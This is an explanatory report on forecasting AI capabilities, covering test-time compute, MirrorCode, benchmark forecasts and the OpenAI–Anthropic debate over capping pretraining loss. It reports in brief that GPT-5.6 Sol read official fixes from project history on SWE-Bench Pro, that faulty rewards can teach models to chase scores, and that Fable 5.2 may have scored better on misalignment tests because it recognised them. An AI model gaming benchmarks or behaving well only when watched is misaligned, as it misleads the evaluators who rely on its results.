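Tillman says there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 could not make effective use of more test-time compute than they had in training. Labs started learning how to get models to do this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some subjects.

R1-Zero's score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which fits this account. But DeepSeek raised the limit during training, so the jump doesn't show how the model would have done with longer answers and no further training. OpenAI's unnumbered charts for o1 don't settle the question either.

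The evidence for newer models is also indirect. AISI and Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models can make use of larger test-time budgets, but this could be because the models extrapolate beyond their training budgets or because developers now train them on longer tasks.

A model could exceed its training limit by dividing a long task into familiar pieces. If a program fails 1,000 tests and each 100,000-token session fixes two of them, 500 sessions will fix them all, using 50 million tokens without any session being longer than those in training. But the model must be able to tell whether a change helped, or later sessions may undo the work of earlier ones. Tillman likewise expects the limit to be higher in mathematics and cybersecurity, where small steps forward are easier to recognise.

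### Rebuilding software with a billion tokens

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original program, read its documentation and check its version against sample tests, but it can't use the internet. Its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones. The first study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. Epoch AI's public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

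Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so gotree doesn't strictly count as solved. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, while many software benchmarks stop runs at $1 to $10.

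Relative to the human work, $251 is very little, between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of an engineer's time assuming a 40-hour week. In Redwood Research's terms, most of the large budget is due to the size of the task. Tillman's definition doesn't separate out task size, because it depends only on compute per task.

A large budget isn't enough by itself. The newsletter Import AI (July 2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, although models have probably seen much of the original code in pretraining. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had memorised.

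### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A single agent works through a task one step at a time, so it can take weeks to use a lot of compute. A team of agents can use the same amount much faster. If the agents share results, each can build on what the others have proved, which isn't possible with independent attempts.

The largest public example is the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published in September 2026. It shows that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settles a question that had been open for about 90 years. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first ones started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a version that software could check.

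ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, reports that the team had about 10,000 agents and that OpenAI estimated the compute cost in the millions of dollars. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work. A total of $1 million to $10 million would be $100 to $1,000 per agent, about the cost of a long MirrorCode run. Each agent may therefore have used a fairly ordinary amount of compute for a long task, and the total may have been large because there were so many agents.

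If OpenAI had trained the model to work in teams of ten, for example, using a team of 10,000 would clearly be compute extrapolation. If OpenAI hadn't trained the model to work in teams at all, using a team would be more like adding an outside method, and the definition would be hard to apply.

The model was also new. OpenAI said it launched the effort partly because of a "step change" in the performance of an internal model. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, but its announcement covered only one. To separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, OpenAI would have to run an older model with the same 10,000 agents and the new model with only one.

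Outside information may have helped too. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, and Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing about their work. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. If a hint narrowed the search, finding the proof without one would have taken more compute.

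OpenAI's next large set of results seems to point to a stronger model. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. However, one prompt can start a run of any length, so the low number of prompts per problem shows how little human guidance the model had, but doesn't show how much compute it used.

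### Higher effort settings

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. Higher effort usually raised the overall score, but on Terminal-Bench every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. At extra-high effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

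Many of these losses may be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once per setting. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at each setting, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues also examined another software benchmark with four attempts per setting. Losses occurred there too, but at rates comparable to chance.

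Sun and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro are a stronger reason for caution. Sol's score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra-high effort. But the test files included the project's history, which could contain the official fix, and Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. With the history removed and internet access restricted, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. Sol's whole gain may have come from looking up answers, although there were only 44 tasks. In the corrected version, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still gained 16 and 18 points between low and maximum effort.

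Results elsewhere are mixed. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models play the video game League of Legends in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low and medium effort and six at high effort. Slower responses may have hurt its performance at high effort, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

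None of this directly tests compute levels beyond those used in training, because developers train some models to follow effort settings. For example, Kimi K3's developer penalised attempts that went over a token budget during training. Even the highest setting may therefore use no more compute than the model used in training.

When software can check the result, a user can start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only after a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this approach raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using extra-high effort. The saving comes from easy tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

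### Mistakes in longer reasoning

More steps also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as adding a list of numbers. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens. At a fixed model size, the success rate fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew:

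success rate = floor + (starting rate − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the problem size, and ν is the increase in size that cuts the part of the success rate above the floor to about 37% of its previous value. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Success would fall this way if each extra number added the same chance of an uncorrected mistake, about 4% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by only about 1.6.

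Laber and colleagues didn't vary the token budget, so their results don't show where extra compute stops helping. The models they used were also much weaker than current ones and had no tools. An agent that can run tests has a better chance of catching a mistake before it affects later work.

Short tests may not reveal how a model will respond to more compute. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) points out that two models with the same success rate can respond differently to a larger compute budget if one mainly has trouble finding a strategy and the other mainly has trouble carrying it out.

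### Why outsiders can't measure extrapolation

An evaluator can measure how a model's score changes with test-time compute, but can't tell how much of the curve is extrapolation without knowing N, the highest level of test-time compute used in training. Suppose a score rises until 10 million tokens and then levels off. The same curve could come from a model trained on tasks of up to 100,000 tokens, which would put the ceiling at 100 times N, or from a model trained on tasks of 10 million tokens, which would involve no extrapolation.

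Costs offer a rough check on whether a run used more compute per task than training did. If a laboratory spends $1 billion on reinforcement learning, $10 million, or 1% of that, would pay for about 40,000 runs at $251 each or 3,800 at $2,600. A laboratory could plausibly have trained a model on that many long coding tasks, so MirrorCode alone is weak evidence of extrapolation. The same $10 million would pay for only a few runs as large as the Navier–Stokes one. Training on them would also be slow, since at 88 hours per attempt a developer could make only about 100 sequential updates a year. The Navier–Stokes run therefore probably used far more compute per task than the model's training did.

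Tillman suspects laboratories already track extrapolation in their own models. Outside researchers could measure it in open models whose training limits are public, such as R1-Zero. But those models are well behind frontier models, in which Tillman thinks extrapolation has only recently appeared.

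## Capability forecasts compared with outcomes

If forecasts based on pretraining systematically miss later gains, they should be too low more often than too high, and the shortfall should come from post-training and test-time compute. Several forecasters have published predictions that can now be checked.

### The 2021 forecast for competition mathematics

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, the set of competition problems later used to test R1-Zero. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters collectively expected 12.7% by June 2022. On 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, Google reported that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%.

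The result was far out in the tail of the crowd's distribution. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but Samotsvety, a separate group without that limit, had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score even by 2026.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports scores that show where the improvement came from. The researchers trained three sizes of PaLM further on mathematical text to make Minerva. For each problem, they then sampled 64 answers from the largest model, or 256 from each of the two smaller ones, and took the most common answer.

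| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The best score rose by 43.4 points in a year. The largest PaLM model accounts for 1.9 of those points, further training for 24.8, and voting for 16.7. The crowd's forecast was about 4 points too high for PaLM alone, but much too low for the system with further training and voting.

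The forecasters used judgement, drawing on past trends, comparable cases and expert opinion, rather than calculating a score from compute. A formula would also have underpredicted Minerva's score. The two smaller PaLM models imply 7.6% for the largest if scores gain the same number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and 14% if each tenfold increase multiplies the score by the same factor. Both are reasonable predictions of PaLM's 8.8%, but they are at least 36 points below Minerva's score, which the forecasts were judged against.

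Minerva's further training is less clearly post-training, because the model still learned by predicting the next token, on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. The largest model trained on 26 billion tokens, using about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or a seventh of Chinchilla's training compute. Microsoft AI would call this mid-training. If it counts as pretraining, then pretraining produced 27 of the 43 points. Even so, a scaling law fitted to PaLM's original data would have missed the gain, because most of it came from changing the data.

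The crowd also underestimated scores on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, predicting 57.1% when the result was about 68%. Post-training can't explain that miss, because Chinchilla, a base model, had already scored 67.6%. Hypermind's median forecast in July 2022 for June 2023 was also too low, at 72.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which Steinhardt attributed mainly to scale. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress by underestimating pretraining alone.

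Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH in 2023, made just after Minerva, was slightly too high under the contest's rules. The best permitted result was 69.6%, from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, and Steinhardt had given a 59% chance of a higher score. The rules excluded a trained verifier that added about 10 points, because its training data included off-limits problems. They also barred calculators, and GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3% soon afterwards. Whether the forecast was too high or too low depends on which of these methods count.

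### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had much more success with narrower questions. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss matched it closely.

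The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For a group of problems, it assumed that:

−average(log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. In a hypothetical example, the left-hand side equals 3 for a small model, so its typical pass rate is about 5%. If k is 0.1, a thousand times the compute halves the left-hand side to 1.5 and raises the typical pass rate to 22%.

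Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded a prediction for each group. Its chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from attempts that all fail. So it leaves out the problems on which a larger model might show a new ability. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". One example is judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on a test of this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

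None of these predictions covered what post-training, tools or repeated attempts would add. On multiple-choice exam questions, the GPT-4 base model and the post-trained version did equally well on average, so ignoring post-training would have barely affected a forecast's accuracy. On METR's agent tasks, however, post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. OpenAI's success shows that developers can predict a base model's performance on tasks that smaller models already solve occasionally, but not that they can predict what the finished product can do.

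### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Longer forecasts need a measure that lasts longer than a single benchmark, since new benchmarks often saturate within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

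Software fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to the known scores. It can compare two models that have no test in common if other models' scores link their tests. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute, so a given improvement in scores counts the same whether it came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. A forecast that extends the index's trend therefore includes the effects of post-training but doesn't explain them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, warn that extrapolating the trend ignores whatever drives it.

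Using one number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some scores come from outside sources that ran models in different scaffolds, so the scaffold may account for part of the difference between two models.

### The faster trend since reasoning models

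Epoch AI's first analysis of the index dated the speed-up to April 2024, which seemed too early for reasoning models to explain all of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested each on later models. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the index best. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated slopes of 14 points per year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

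The early date may be an artefact of the fit. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was already almost 5 points above the line for other models. A single line that can bend but can't jump has to bend before September to make up that difference. The two lines cross at around February 2024, so such a fit would show a change of pace in roughly the spring even if nothing had changed until September.

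The cause is harder to establish than the timing, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and visible reasoning within the same few months, and the data can't separate their effects. Growth in METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index also sped up, but these measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so models have less opportunity to use what reasoning training adds. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected.

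Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The table compares that score with the values three trends imply for the same month. The first value comes from extending Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, and the second from converting Ho and colleagues' estimated growth rate into ECI points.

| Basis of the forecast | Top score in November 2026 |
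|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 146 |
| Ho and colleagues, late 2025 | 167 |
| Reasoning models, to June 2026 | 168 |
| Actual | 174 |

The oldest trend missed by 28 points, and its forecast for late 2026 is lower than the score GPT-5 reached in August 2025. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks can therefore still be wrong when developers find a new way to improve models. The later forecasts, which already reflected the effect of reasoning training, missed by 6 or 7 points. Fable 5.2 was near the top of the 90% range that Epoch AI's line gave for that date. GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder at 169, was also above the line. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research but call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point".

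Other forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Around the start of the year, one forecaster added a year's growth to the record of 154 and predicted 169. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, predicted the length of software tasks that models would complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March, that prediction already looked too conservative.

### A stronger model with less training compute

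GPT-5 is the clearest case in which training compute would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, which came out only about five months earlier. At the pace of non-reasoning models, that gain would have taken about two years.

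Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so they could multiply post-training compute without adding much to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques achieved the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind.

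OpenAI could presumably have built an even stronger model by applying the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more compute for every experiment, good training problems take time to make, and competitors were ahead in coding.

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. It matches Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models, so it probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. "Training compute" here covers only the final run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, it's unclear whether that model's compute should count.

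The largest training runs were growing about fivefold per year, which comes to more than 50 times over the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most of the best models released in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A forecaster who expected the best models to come from the largest runs would have greatly overestimated their compute and underestimated what each unit of it could achieve. These errors could partly cancel, so the forecast might look good for the wrong reasons. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth shows the first error alone, since it used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors' best models.

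Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. Post-training compute can grow much faster than pretraining compute only while it is a small share of the total, and by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Forecasting post-training directly

A forecaster who starts from compute could add a separate estimate for post-training. SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, tried this by extending the 2023 survey of compute-equivalent gains into a trend over time. It wanted to know how much more dangerous a stolen, leaked or openly released model might become, since users can keep improving such a model for years with better tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and the developer can't take it back.

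SaferAI made only very rough estimates of the rate of improvement and described much of the work as guesswork. It published the work to get comments before experiments began. Its main conclusion was that the existing data were insufficient. One important gap was how well different techniques combine, which the 2023 survey had also left largely open. In a forecast covering several years, as techniques accumulate, this gap would be the largest source of uncertainty.

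SaferAI also wanted to test dangerous abilities directly, since an average over many tasks can hide a large gain on a dangerous one. A direct forecast of post-training would be more informative than a benchmark trend because we could use it to predict what would happen if reinforcement learning stalled or a new technique appeared, but so far there is much less data to base it on.

### Forecasts that were too high

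Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In the 2021 contest, progress was slower than predicted on one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image classifiers could resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures. A larger test comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores here include o3's results, which OpenAI announced while the survey was being prepared or answered.

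| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were about right, two were too low and one was too high. The RE-Bench forecast may also have been a little low, because the result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks and newer models might have scored higher.

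Forecasters had considered post-training when predicting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that coding suited reasoning models especially well, and others that laboratories were training specifically for this test. Both arguments were reasonable, but the forecast was 7 points too high. For Cybench, some forecasters considered a factor unrelated to how models improve. They expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores because those scores would attract scrutiny.

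These forecasters were far from typical, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That outlook might have led them to overestimate progress more often than they did. Their record suggests that people who know about reasoning models and recent trends can forecast benchmark results fairly well a year ahead, with errors in both directions. The 2022 forecasts and the extension of the old ECI trend missed by much more, and both were made before a new method came into wide use.

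Forecasts of real-world effects were less accurate, and again some were too low and others too high. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

High index scores can also lead forecasters to expect too much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index.

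## OpenAI's proposal to pace AI by pretraining loss, and Anthropic's reply

Forecasters have rarely been able to compare a frontier model's pretraining loss with its final capability, because laboratories usually keep the loss secret. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss figures while arguing over whether laboratories should use pretraining loss to limit how fast AI develops. These figures are the most direct evidence so far of how much of a model's final capability a pretraining measure captures.

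### Pachocki's case for perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques used to build AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He calls this training a compressor, because any good predictor of text can also be used to compress it. A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes about one bit to store, and one given 1/8 takes about three. A model that predicts a text better can therefore be used to compress it into a smaller file.

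OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems. This is a drop from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, which would make a compressed file 23% smaller if the number of tokens stayed the same.

Most of the fall in pretraining loss was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and about 0.156 per year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

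Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, OpenAI would enter that range in two to three months and reach the bottom of it in about four. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and points out that current tests may not cover them. Part of the argument for using loss is that a falling loss might be a sign that new capabilities are likely, even ones that no benchmark tests.

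*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the proposal. Developers would adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed perplexity as a shared measure on 30 November, but *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

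*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, then adds others. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, don't correspond to any particular test of what a model can do, and leave out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 47% of the reducible loss. If the floor is 0.7, the fall removed 79%, and no model could get below the top of Pachocki's range.

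### Models with the same loss and very different scores

Jared Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

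To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added many internal benchmarks, so the scores don't match the public ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version and 174 on the public index. The table gives Kaplan's figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese-language account of the essay.

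| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain must have come from post-training and longer reasoning. The three Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of their 10.5-point gain, 7.6 points came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

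GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most.

The same table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both non-reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. When post-training is roughly similar, a better base model seems to make a better finished model.

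More support comes from the Claude models of 2026, including three that Anthropic had not released.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

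In 20 of the 21 pairs among these seven models, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is the August internal model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly below it. But the models with lower losses were mostly newer, and Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training at the same time, so the table can't show how much of the 16-point rise came from pretraining.

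### No fixed exchange rate

Even if lower loss raises capability, a forecaster still needs to know by how much, and in OpenAI's figures the answer varies widely with the models compared. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the score rose about 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (loss 0.761, score 176.4), it rose about 1.9 points for each 0.01. From GPT-4o to o3, the same calculation gives 110 points, which is meaningless as an estimate of what pretraining contributes.

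The timing of changes in loss and capability doesn't match either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 the main exception. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that public index scores began rising faster in 2024, in the middle of this flat period. When the loss began falling seven times as fast in 2026, capability progress did not speed up by nearly as much, as METR also noted.

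Someone who watched only OpenAI's pretraining loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024 and then probably expected too much from 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Even a precise forecast of the loss would not have been enough to predict those capabilities.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date and doesn't give training compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) says he would like to see the same data plotted against FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether the recent fall in loss came from larger training runs or from better data and methods. A forecast based on compute could have missed the fall as well as what happened afterwards.

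### Why the two companies' losses can't be compared

GPT-4o's loss is 0.904 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 0.279, but each company used its own test data and units. Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not the losses themselves.

Tokenizers alone can cause a large difference in average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 2,000, their average losses are 0.92 and 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

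Laboratories could easily fix this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a shared data set without much trouble. The choice of text would still matter, since a model trained heavily on code will do better on code.

The same problem may affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out code. Toby Ord suggests the sudden bend in the curve might be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. These concerns apply more to the sevenfold acceleration than to Kaplan's main examples, because GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss and came out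 within a year of each other.

### How a developer could raise its loss on purpose

Kaplan also objects that a laboratory could get around a limit by making its loss look worse. Developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A laboratory could change this schedule, train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks each of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning.

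A worse pretraining loss would barely hurt the company's sales, because customers pay for finished models. Getting a low score on a general capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching such misreporting.

A model could have infinite loss and still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. Auditors would notice this trick at once, and they could look for subtler ones by reading the training code or by briefly training the model to recover hidden abilities. They would find it harder to judge a company that switched to predicting several tokens at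 a time and said it had good technical reasons.

Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. The objection also applies mainly to future figures. Neither company faced a limit when it trained the models in Kaplan's tables, so neither had this reason to raise its losses.

### Whether a cap would make reinforcement learning more dangerous

If laboratories could no longer improve their base models, they would have a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to apply it very heavily to small, cheap base models, and perhaps to include ordinary next-token prediction in the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

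Kaplan thinks this would be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He also published automated misalignment scores (lower is better) for four models that went through post-training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but this is weak evidence because there are only four models, and Fable 5.2, which also showed the most awareness of being tested, may have behaved better because it recognised the test.

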